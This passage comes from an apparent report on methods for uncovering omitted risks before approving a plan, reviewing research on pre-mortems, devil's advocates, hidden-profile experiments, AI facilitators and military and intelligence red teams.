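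The comparison with brainstorming also doesn't show which part of the pre-mortem helped. Brainstorming usually means talking, while a pre-mortem in Klein's form starts with silent writing. If groups that talk from the start lose ideas, as in the meta-analysis that Keysor and colleagues cite, the pre-mortem teams might have done better because of the writing rather than the imagined failure. This matters to an approver because asking reviewers to write separately is simpler than running a pre-mortem. To find out, researchers would have to compare reviewers who silently write what might go wrong with reviewers who imagine that the plan has failed and silently write what went wrong.

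Gallop and colleagues explain the result by saying that a pre-mortem neutralises "deliberate ignorance", which Kutsch and Hall found among IT managers, and brings out differing views within a team. Deliberate ignorance seems unlikely here, because Gallop's teams had only just received the torpedo plan and would lose nothing if it looked bad. They more likely thought of risks that had not occurred to them before, which makes the result more relevant to outside reviewers than to teams that are hiding something.

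The experiment was also small. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, or only about ten per technique. One torpedo plan is a narrow basis for conclusions about software, hospitals or bridges, and an engineer who knew naval history might have recognised the case. A team that lists more risks also has more chances of matching one on the key, so a full score would weigh matches against false alarms. If a pre-mortem team lists 30 risks and matches two, while a brainstorming team lists 12 and matches one, the pre-mortem team has found twice as many omitted risks, but the approver has to look into 28 other items instead of 11. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a torpedo but probably isn't for an office move.

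Real projects have used pre-mortems too. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US energy sites, reviewed 39 of them at the Savannah River nuclear site. Newer experiments have not always asked teams to suppose that their plan has already failed. *Tackling upcoming projects*, an experimental study from 2023, for example, examines the "event preview", in which a team imagines a coming project, considers the result it wants and discusses the pitfalls, much as it would in a good planning meeting.

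### Blaming the weather

The largest set of experiments raises a problem with asking proposers to run the exercise on themselves. For *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) recruited 2,345 people online for three studies and a pilot. In the studies, 937 people predicted results in the NBA basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions in fantasy football, a game in which players score points from real athletes' performances, and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. The researchers paid for good results in everything except the health study.

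Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result (called a preparade), imagined the result with no hint of whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Afterwards everyone could try to improve their prospects, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, and rated their confidence. The predictions and goals were the participants' own, so nobody in these studies was reviewing another person's plan.

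As in the student experiments, the pre-mortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with the preparade. People who imagined a bad result were also more likely to attribute it to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues found no difference between the groups in what people did to improve their result.

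In basketball, an outside cause is often the right answer, because someone predicting the playoffs has no influence on whether a star player gets hurt. Part of the difference between the groups may also come from people who imagined success and took too much credit for it. On a list of risks, an outside cause can be a good item, because a project can prepare for bad weather or a change in the law. But if proposers explain failure mainly by outside events, they will write fewer items about their own estimates, their designs and the skills they lack, which are the items an approver cannot easily guess.

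Klein's examples show how this might look. In the session where one executive blamed the CEO's retirement, another blamed a government agency that had revised its policies. Both are outside events that wouldn't embarrass anyone in the room. The laptop problem and the missing time before the corporate review, by contrast, were faults in the plan. A pre-mortem can bring out both kinds of cause, and Gandhi's result suggests only that outside causes come more easily to people whose own work is at stake.

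If people blame outside causes to spare themselves, reviewers who did not write the plan should be more willing to say that the planner underestimated the work or chose the wrong design. This is an inference, because Gandhi and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain the failure of a stranger's plan. Such reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and blame the planner for what circumstances caused, an error psychologists have often described in people who watch others fail. An approver cannot act on "the team was incompetent" but can use last year's records to check a comment such as "the schedule assumes that two engineers can do in March what took four of them all of last spring."

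Whether AI systems also blame outside causes is a separate question. Some researchers already give language models pre-mortem prompts for forecasting, as in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), but Product on Purpose acknowledges that all the evidence in its guide comes from human subjects. An approver who asks an AI agent to run a pre-mortem on its own plan therefore has no good reason to assume that the agent will be franker about its errors than the basketball predictors were about theirs.

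As a simple precaution, the leader can say that the project failed because of a mistake in the plan, rather than only that it failed, and add that the weather was fine, the budget held and the CEO stayed. Reviewers then have to look for the mistake. They will miss outside risks, but a proposer has little reason to hide those and has probably declared most of them already.

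## Experiments on assigned devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In a pre-mortem, everyone considers how the plan might fail. A devil's advocate does this alone or in a small team, while the rest of the group listens and is free to disagree. The advocate may raise good objections, but the others know the advocate was told to object, and psychologists have found that this knowledge matters. Management researchers have compared devil's advocacy with other ways of reaching a decision for about fifty years and have mostly found that it helps. The two groups of researchers measured different things, and hardly any of them counted the risks the advocate uncovered.

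### Criticism, with or without a counter-plan

Suppose a hospital's planning team recommends moving all its appointments to a new computer system over one weekend. In devil's advocacy, the team writes down its recommendation and the assumptions behind it, such as that the old records will transfer cleanly and the staff will be trained in time. The advocate then writes the best case against the recommendation, arguing for example that the trial transfer covered only one clinic, half the night staff have had no training, and the hospital has no way to return to the old system on Monday morning. The advocate offers no other plan. The planners answer or revise, the advocate may object again, and whoever has the authority decides.

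Dialectical inquiry starts from the same document, but the challengers reverse its assumptions and build a plan on the result. For example, if they assume that the records will not transfer cleanly, they might propose that the hospital move one clinic at a time over six months. The two sides debate the assumptions, and the decision-maker picks one of the plans or writes a third. The management researcher Richard Cosier regarded the counter-plan as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and thought that decision-makers might get the same benefit from criticism alone. A counter-plan takes longer to write than an objection, but it can reveal a risk that people have stopped noticing. A plan to move one clinic at a time makes it obvious that the weekend plan cannot be reversed.

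Experimenters usually compared these methods with an "expert" approach, in which a staff expert analyses the problem and recommends one course of action, and nobody contests it. This is much like approving a plan based only on the planner's own document. Other experiments compared them with a consensus group, whose members talk until they agree.

### What the laboratory comparisons scored

Much of the early research used a prediction task. Participants repeatedly predicted a result from several imperfect indicators, such as a company's financial figures, learning as they went. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) compared how well people predicted under each of the three methods. In another experiment, Cosier varied the difficulty of the goal and the setting of the decision. He found no overall difference between devil's advocacy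 and dialectical inquiry, but the order in which people met the settings did make a difference. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also saw signs of an order effect in their results, and argued that it cast serious doubt on how earlier researchers had set up the two methods.

An approver can take little from these tasks. Somebody who learns to weigh three indicators correctly has not noticed that a fourth is missing.

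The experiment in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* more closely resembles the approval of a plan. Participants proposed strategies for a company after studying its case with an expert's report alone, the report and a critique, the report and a counter-plan, or no help. People who read the written critique thought of more strategic alternatives than those who read the written counter-plan or the report alone. The critique also weakened the influence of the expert's report on their final recommendations, which the counter-plan did not. But people who read the critique thought of fewer alternatives within the company's functional areas, such as marketing or production, than people who had no help. Like a declared list of risks, a critique may draw attention to some parts of a plan and away from others, so an approver can't assume that it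 covers the whole plan.

Devil's advocacy also helped groups. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members could do alone. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, but consensus groups did not. An approver who lets a group of reviewers talk until they agree may therefore do no better than one who asks a single reviewer.

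Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these methods since the first in 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, whereas those in the field were practising managers with a leader in charge. Exceptions include the fast-advancing middle managers who took part in the experiment in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989). The field results are harder to interpret because a company that tries dialectical inquiry on a strategy cannot know what it would have decided without it.

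*A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) combined studies statistically to resolve a dispute about which method was better, but reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. Later researchers more often cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as support for devil's advocacy, though they describe it differently. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) take it to show that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it for the quality of group decisions. The difference matters to an approver who has to choose between sending a written critique to one decision-maker and seating a critic in a meeting, because evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other.

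The meta-analysis averages scores for predictions and recommendations. If an advocate finds three omitted risks in a plan that is still the best one available, the group's recommendation stays the same and its score does not rise. A group can also get full marks when an advocate talks it out of a bad plan for a mistaken reason. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that contesting a recommendation tends to improve decisions, but weak evidence that an advocate finds risks the planner left out.

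### Somebody who means it

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate privately held the view they were arguing, some knew that the advocate privately rejected it, and some did not know what the advocate believed. The sincere dissenter led people to find more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

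Surprisingly, assigning someone the role of devil's advocate apparently reduced the effect of their objections even when they believed them. The group knew that this advocate was sincere, and the only difference from the sincere dissenter was the assigned role. An approver who finds a reviewer with real doubts about a plan should therefore ask for those doubts without assigning the reviewer the role of devil's advocate.

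In an earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues describe, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people reconsider when they discover that someone else really believes something different. She thinks people are wrong to assume that an assigned critic has the same effect as a sincere one because both supply the same information. She adds that even a mistaken dissenter helps, because the majority's power lies in its unanimity, which a single challenge breaks.

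Most of this is consistent with the management experiments. Schwenk and his colleagues compared a devil's advocate with an uncontested recommendation or an unstructured discussion, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. An assigned critic can therefore be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one.

Whether a devil's advocate improves people's decisions or strengthens their initial views probably depends on whose view the advocate attacks. In the expert experiments, the advocate criticised somebody else's report, in which the participants had no stake. The participants in Nemeth's studies had views of their own, and an opponent who was visibly playing a part gave them practice in answering objections without much reason to doubt themselves. If this explanation is right, a devil's advocate will be more useful to an approver reading a stranger's plan than to the team that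 wrote it. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly, so this remains a guess, but it fits the basketball study, in which proposers blamed outside causes for their own failures.

Nemeth does see one respectable substitute for a real dissenter. Once the investment firm Finchwood Capital has decided to buy a stock, it requires a memo on why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write and runs to many pages, and the writer has to defend it under questioning. She thinks this comes close to authentic dissent because the writer has to take the possibility of error seriously. The memo is much more like the written case that the Promoter of the Faith had to prepare against a candidate for sainthood than like ten minutes of objections at the end of a meeting. However, she offers it as a promising practice at one firm, without a controlled test.

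An assigned devil's advocate may also work better in a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people privately how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three who agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind appointed a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course fell in groups with both real disagreement and an advocate. An approver might therefore appoint an advocate to ensure that an existing disagreement gets a proper hearing, rather than to make up for a lack of disagreement.

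### Facts that only one person holds

In the experiments described so far, everybody could usually see the same material. But when a risk is omitted, often only one person knows the relevant fact. Psychologists study this situation with the *hidden profile*, a task in which a group has all the facts it needs between them, but no member has enough to see the right answer.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. When all the members had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option. When the researchers spread the same information among the members, only 18% did.

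Schulz-Hardt and colleagues built a version in which three students play an airline's selection committee and choose one of four pilots. Candidate C is the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others has four good points and six bad ones. Every member learns all four good points of each weaker candidate but only two of the six bad points, and each member learns a different two. Each member therefore sees four strengths and two weaknesses in every weaker candidate, while the best one looks evenly balanced.

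The same thing can happen with a plan. If three reviewers all know its four advantages and each knows of two problems that the others don't, each will think it a fairly good plan, although together they know of six problems.

The students studied their fact sheets, privately named their preferred pilot, and then gave the sheets back. The researchers used these answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, so all the disagreement was sincere. They told every group that each member held some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Other groups had all the facts from the start.

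| How the group started | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, which supports Nemeth's remark about mistaken dissenters. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts. The groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and brought up 54%. One group that agreed exchanged no facts. Its members said which pilot they preferred, found that they had all chosen the same one, and ended the discussion. An approval meeting can also end without any exchange of facts when everyone arrives in favour of the plan.

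The evidence for the improvement from 7% to 26% is weak. The result is barely statistically significant, and earlier attempts to show the same effect had failed. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 12% of groups with conflicting preferences found the best option, compared with 24% of groups that agreed. In a 2002 study by some of the same researchers as the pilot experiment, groups with one dissenter solved the task 5% of the time. Even in the pilot experiment, three-quarters of the groups that disagreed but had no supporter of the right answer got it wrong, although they had every fact they needed.

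The 62% also calls for caution, because the researchers could not randomly assign which students would prefer the best candidate. That depended on how each student weighed their facts. An approver cannot choose to have a reviewer who is right either, but can make sure that more of the facts reach everyone. The groups that had all the facts never failed.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that teams using devil's advocacy made better decisions on hidden-profile tasks than teams in free discussion. Those teams also had more personal friction, which the paper warns could get in the way of carrying out the decision. It recommends the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and expects the benefit to shrink when the facts are more thoroughly hidden. De Dreu and Weingart likewise report that the gains from disagreement break down quickly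 as conflict becomes more intense. Friction is less of a problem for an approver whose reviewers disband after the review than for a team that has to keep working together.

It is less clear why an advocate would help, since arguing against the favoured option does not teach the advocate anything new. The objections probably prolong the discussion and prompt others to mention facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and these replies may matter more than the advocate's own arguments.

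### AI models in the part

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people playing devil's advocate struggled to argue points they did not believe and raised superficial objections. It also notes that constantly playing the antagonist strains relations with colleagues. Israel's military intelligence has given the job to a permanent unit, but few organisations can afford one. A language model can raise objections continually without straining those relations.

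The same study describes an earlier experiment in which a language model challenged the conclusions of groups making risk predictions. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, made better decisions. Experimenters can check the answers to such tasks, but the groups were predicting an outcome rather than looking for items missing from a list.

In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member of a group with an AI devil's advocate reported feeling less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A junior reviewer with a real doubt might speak up after hearing the AI object, even if the AI persuades nobody. But another participant increasingly ignored the AI as the discussion went on, as one would expect once people realize that it objects to everything.

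Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI model in a hidden-profile task. By text chat, 138 online groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. In two of the three conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it rated an intervention as likely to help. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know the candidates' qualities. Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly. With the AI, 26 of 46 groups (57%) chose correctly when it wrote to each member privately, and the same number did when it wrote to the whole group.

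This is a large improvement from a program that had no information about the right answer. But the groups also received summaries and nudges, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the conversation persuaded the third. The private messages fit this explanation, since they raised the success rate as much as the group messages did without significantly increasing the number of private facts that people shared about the best candidate. Agreement is a doubtful benefit for an approval, because if one of three reviewers still has an objection at the end, the approver needs to hear it.

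An earlier and larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), had a less encouraging result. It gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile about which city should host a sporting event. The AI, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons, but did not play devil's advocate. People shared more information, but the groups did not choose significantly better, and neither did groups with a human facilitator. The two experiments also differed in the model, the size of the groups, the task and the timing of the messages, so comparing them cannot show whether the devil's advocate explains the different results.

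An AI model told to object is playing an assigned role, as are AI reviewers prompted to disagree with one another. If Nemeth is right that a dissenter's belief is what moves people, better arguments from newer models may not make assigned dissent as effective as sincere dissent. An approver who wants something closer to a second opinion could ask a model to assess the plan without telling it which side to take, and see whether it objects.

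### Choosing the reviewers

These experiments give an approver more reason to choose reviewers for what they know than for the role they will play. For the hospital's weekend move, useful reviewers would include the technician who ran the trial transfer, a night-shift manager, and a clerk from a clinic whose records were not in the trial. They don't need to be argumentative. Each may even like the plan, as the students liked the weaker pilots, and still know two things that count against it.

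Real disagreement comes next. An approver can look for it as the experimenters did, by privately asking possible reviewers what they think of the plan and then inviting some who disagree, which takes a few emails. Dissenters help most when they favour a good alternative. An approver seldom knows beforehand whether they do, but in the pilot experiment disagreement seemed to help somewhat even when nobody favoured the best candidate. If everybody likes the plan, an assigned critic is still worth having, preferably one who has several days to write the case against it and addresses it to the approver instead of the planning team.

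Reviewers should give the approver their facts in writing before any meeting. In the pilot experiment, members knew that each of them held unique information, yet they brought up only 55% of the facts that one person held, compared with 79% of those that everyone knew. They were working from memory, and reviewers with notes might do better. But a page from each reviewer headed "things I know about this that the others may not" takes little time to write, and people who say little in meetings can fill it in as easily as those who talk a lot.

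## Records from armed forces, intelligence services and large projects

Psychologists who run a hidden-profile experiment know which pilot is best, so they can score every group's choice. Generals, intelligence chiefs and project managers have no known right answer to score against, and their records of red teams, devil's advocates and pre-mortems are mostly stories and counts. But these records cover what the people in charge did after a reviewer raised a risk, which the experiments leave out.

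### How a red team works through a plan

Intelligence agencies use set procedures, called structured analytic techniques, to check an argument. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2017) summarises a US government guide that sorts them into three kinds. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions explicit, contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques produce other ways events could go. A red team reviewing a plan uses all three, roughly in that order.

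The check begins by listing what has to be true for the plan to work, including things the planner thought too obvious to write down. For example, a hospital that wants to move its appointments to a new system in one weekend assumes, probably without noticing, that no major accident will fill the emergency department that weekend.

The team then tests each assumption. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper whose analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they gave the evidence for and against it, the gaps in what they knew, and what would follow if it was wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on it. An approver short of time can start with the assumptions that matter most and have the weakest support.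 Asking whether an assumption is out of date suits the hospital, where the trial transfer may have worked in March on a software version the supplier has since replaced.

Next the team looks at the plan from the opponent's side. Unless its members have studied what the opponent says and does, they will probably assume that the opponent weighs costs and benefits as they would, a mistake analysts call mirror imaging. One paper in the RAND sample set out scenarios from a foreign government's point of view, but readers could not tell whether that government had considered them or the analysts had only imagined that it had. Most civilian plans have no opponent, but they depend on people with their own interests. For example, a software supplier who is paid on the day the hospital's system goes live has a reason to call a doubtful transfer a success.

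The team also writes an alternative account. It can start from an unwelcome event and work backwards to its causes, or it can argue a complete rival case. Intelligence analysts call the first a "what if" exercise, and it closely resembles a pre-mortem. The second is known as Team A/Team B. Artner and colleagues found one CIA paper of the second kind and thought it needed two additions: a statement of whether the analysts really disagreed or were only arguing sides for the exercise, and a list of observable signs, or indicators, that would show which account was coming true. At the hospital, an indicator might be that more than one record in 200 fails to open by noon on Saturday.

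Finally, the team tells the decision-maker how likely each problem is. US intelligence agencies use fixed phrases for this, so that "very likely" means a chance of roughly 80%. Without a common scale, reviewers may mean different things by "serious concern", and a decision-maker who dislikes the message can choose the milder reading.

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on red teaming stresses that the team should be independent and should serve the person who has to make the decision. If the team reports through the planner, the planner can soften its findings. However, a team far from the planners may lack their information, while a team that sits among them has to keep working with them. Three well-known red teams and devil's advocates were placed differently in relation to the planners and had different results.

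### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976, under pressure from a board of presidential advisers, CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts examine the secret material that the agency used to estimate Soviet forces. The experts became known as Team B and the agency's analysts as Team A. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. It concluded that the CIA's analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and had underestimated the Soviet drive for military superiority.

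Team B had found a real weakness in method, since mirror imaging does mislead analysts, but its own forecasts did badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. When it found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without listening for them, it suggested that such a system might already be in service, undetected. By that reasoning, both finding the system and failing to find it would support the claim. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the choice of members, who came from one end of the range of opinion. A CIA review in 1989 concluded that the agency's own estimates, which Team B had thought too mild, had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Pipes continued to defend the panel's reading of Soviet doctrine.

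Team B's members believed what they wrote, and sincere dissenters persuade people better than assigned advocates do. Their conclusions reached the newspapers and helped opponents of arms control, and Pipes later joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff. Sincerity made their dissent more influential but not more accurate. An approver seeking reviewers who disagree with a plan should therefore choose them from more than one side and ask each what evidence would change their mind.

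### A sunken fleet, refloated

The US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game for trying out new ways of fighting. A Blue force representing the United States faced a Red force representing a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger, which left Blue's electronic surveillance little to intercept, and struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

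The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted what Red could do, for instance by making it reveal air defences that Van Riper would have kept hidden, and he gave up his command in protest. Officials answered that thousands of troops were taking part and that the exercise had many other things to test. That is a reasonable defence of the restart, since stopping in the first days would have wasted the rest of the exercise, but it does not justify claiming afterwards that the game had confirmed the new ways of fighting. The command later conceded in its own report that the limits on Red had eventually scripted the ending.

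Red found a danger that the planners had not prepared for, as a red team is meant to, and acting it out made it harder to dismiss than a paragraph in a report. But the people whose ideas were being tested also controlled the rules. If the hospital's planners rehearse the weekend move and the rehearsal collapses on Saturday morning, they may well restart it so that the Sunday staff get their practice. The approver should still receive the Saturday result in writing that day, and the planners should answer it separately from whatever happened after the restart.

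### Four warnings before 7 October

Israel has the longest record of a standing devil's advocate. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised it with an invasion, although its intelligence services had ample signs of one. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that military intelligence had held to a fixed idea that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. On the commission's recommendation, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own prevailing assessments. According to a commentary in the magazine Al Majalla, the department dates from 1974 and is nicknamed Ifha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes a similar but little-known attempt by American intelligence agencies after the same war.

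According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a university blog, the Israeli unit once correctly argued, against naval intelligence, that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles able to hit ships. The navy did not accept this, so the crew of a warship off Lebanon in 2006 had not switched on its anti-missile system.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza invaded southern Israel, surprising Israel's leaders. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report, says the head of the unit had challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He circulated papers to senior decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He made the same argument in a speech at an annual intelligence conference on 26 September, and again in front of the head of military intelligence the next day, ten days before the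 attack.

He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it felt threatened by Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs that its Palestinian rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. This was a good argument about motives, but it apparently did not describe an invasion. According to a headline listed among the sources of *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". The story also rests on a letter he wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack, when everybody in Israeli intelligence had reasons to show that they had seen it coming. However, he named occasions and recipients, so other people could have contradicted him.

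The detailed warnings came from elsewhere. More than a year before the attack, intelligence officials had seen a 40-page account of Hamas's invasion plan, which they called Jericho Wall. On 19 September 2023 the signals intelligence unit issued a dossier on Hamas exercises that rehearsed raids on Israeli towns and military posts. A non-commissioned officer in the unit then wrote to several officers that Hamas had practised the plan and could carry it out on command. According to Fabian, in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer*, the intelligence officer of the division responsible for Gaza had dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary", and the army removed him in November 2025. Women soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported almost daily drills, and a commander threatened one of them with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

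The devil's advocate had a reason to doubt the general belief, and junior staff had the facts that made the doubt urgent. Nobody put the two together, which would have made a much stronger case than either alone. The junior staff were also sincere dissenters who knew things their superiors did not. In laboratory studies that is about the best position a dissenter can have, but they got no further than the devil's advocate did.

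### Why the warnings did not count

Several inquiries have examined why Israel failed to anticipate Hamas's 2023 attack. The domestic security agency, Shin Bet, concluded that Israel had known of Hamas's plan in some form as early as 2018 but had not considered it realistic (Michigan Public, 2025). *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that an army investigation found the military had grossly underestimated Hamas. In November 2025, a committee that had reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations named six main causes, including failures in the "perception of reality" about Gaza, Israel Today reported. In *Between Two Failures*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph compares the surprise attacks of 1973 and 2023. He finds that the mechanisms meant to create doubt failed both times, and that politicians did not challenge the intelligence they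 were given. He adds that Israel was also short of good intelligence in 2023, which complicates any claim that it had enough information to foresee the attack.

Most of these records were written by the institutions they examine. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the October 7 attack, and *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' fears that evidence will disappear and memories will blur. The explanations below are therefore provisional.

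On the night before the Hamas attack, Israeli military intelligence and the southern command received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, officials found an innocent explanation for each sign, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack. Each explanation was sensible on its own, and Hamas really had activated SIM cards during earlier exercises. But a cautious enemy who rehearses often will always have created such precedents, and five coincidences on one night are much less likely than one.

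Officials also put off the decision until they had more information. Shin Bet reviewed one report from a source in Gaza and concluded that more intelligence would arrive to confirm the plan if it came close to being carried out. But Israel had been cutting back the work that might have supplied that intelligence. In 2021 its signals unit reduced the staff who covered Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and at weekends. By 2023 the army's Gaza division had three people following Hamas's ground forces.

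The unit was also in a weak position. According to Hanauer and Connell, it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Al Majalla's commentary gives another reason, that the unit was rarely right. It worked from the same intelligence as the analysts it contradicted, and its job was to contradict them whether or not they were wrong. Senior officers learned to expect its objections and discount them, much as the participant in a group with an AI devil's advocate came to ignore the AI. Hanauer and Connell recommend techniques such as red teaming and war games, which might have shown that Hamas could carry out the invasion plan, but they doubt whether any number of staff could have persuaded these leaders. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. If captured plans and eyewitness reports could not persuade the leaders, a war game would have had to be very convincing to do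 so.

### What practitioners count

Reports from people who use pre-mortems are much more favorable. Jim Miller, who learned the technique from Van Riper, led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) write in *Conducting a pre-mortem* that, in about two dozen reviews, the red team and its sponsors "never failed to learn something new" from the exercise.

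Whether a group learns "something new" is a weak test of the method, because half an hour of almost any structured discussion will teach a group something, and the phrase covers both a fatal flaw and an interesting detail. Miller and Rosenblum describe three ways the exercise can go wrong in government. Opponents of a strategy can use the results against it, for instance by telling the minister that reviewers found a dozen major problems in an hour. Somebody can leak the results, or the fact that the exercise took place, to the press or Congress. And participants can weaken or delay the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk, although a plan with very little risk may also achieve very little.

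Their solution is to hold pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This probably makes people franker, but nobody can later check which of the imagined failures came true. It also would not work for an approval, because the approver needs to know what the reviewers found and how the planner responded. A short written list with few recipients would keep most of the candour.

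EFCOG, the group of contractors at US energy sites, kept records of 39 pre-mortems at Savannah River. They took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks in total, with between 11 and 60 per session. EFCOG recommends the method as far more efficient than others, measuring efficiency by how many risks a team lists in half a day. It judged the first trial a success because the team listed 46 risks in two hours. Miller and Rosenblum, however, worried that an opponent of a plan would quote "a dozen major problems" found in an hour as a reason to reject it.

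Projects there keep a register of the risks they intend to manage. Of the 425 risks that reached the registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 from a later review of each project activity in turn. If the 425 come from the 19 projects whose risks the group graded, and those projects produced the usual 34 risks each, then the pre-mortems raised about 650 risks and roughly half never reached a register. Presumably some of these were duplicates, some were false alarms, and the team dealt with others on the spot, but EFCOG does not say how many of each.

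Project staff graded 19% of the pre-mortem risks on the registers as high or as outside events of the most serious kind. On the same assumptions, that comes to about three serious risks per project, which may be well worth an afternoon's work. An approver would care about this figure rather than the larger claim of "up to 60 risks".

The 74% figure also overstates the pre-mortem's advantage, because the pre-mortem came first and was credited with every risk that either method would have found, including the obvious ones. By the time of the later review, the team knew the project better and had prompt lists to work from, and it found a similar mix of serious and minor risks among those that remained. If that review had come first, it might have found most of the risks. The registers record what staff expected to go wrong, and nobody at Savannah River compared those expectations with what actually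 happened.

### What the evaluators found

When RAND's researchers asked US intelligence agencies in 2014 how they measured the effect of structured techniques, they found that none did so routinely. Agencies did grade samples of their published analysis for quality, but did not try to grade whether it had been accurate. Artner and colleagues therefore read 63 documents themselves and noted which ones used a technique openly:

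| Sample | Documents | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

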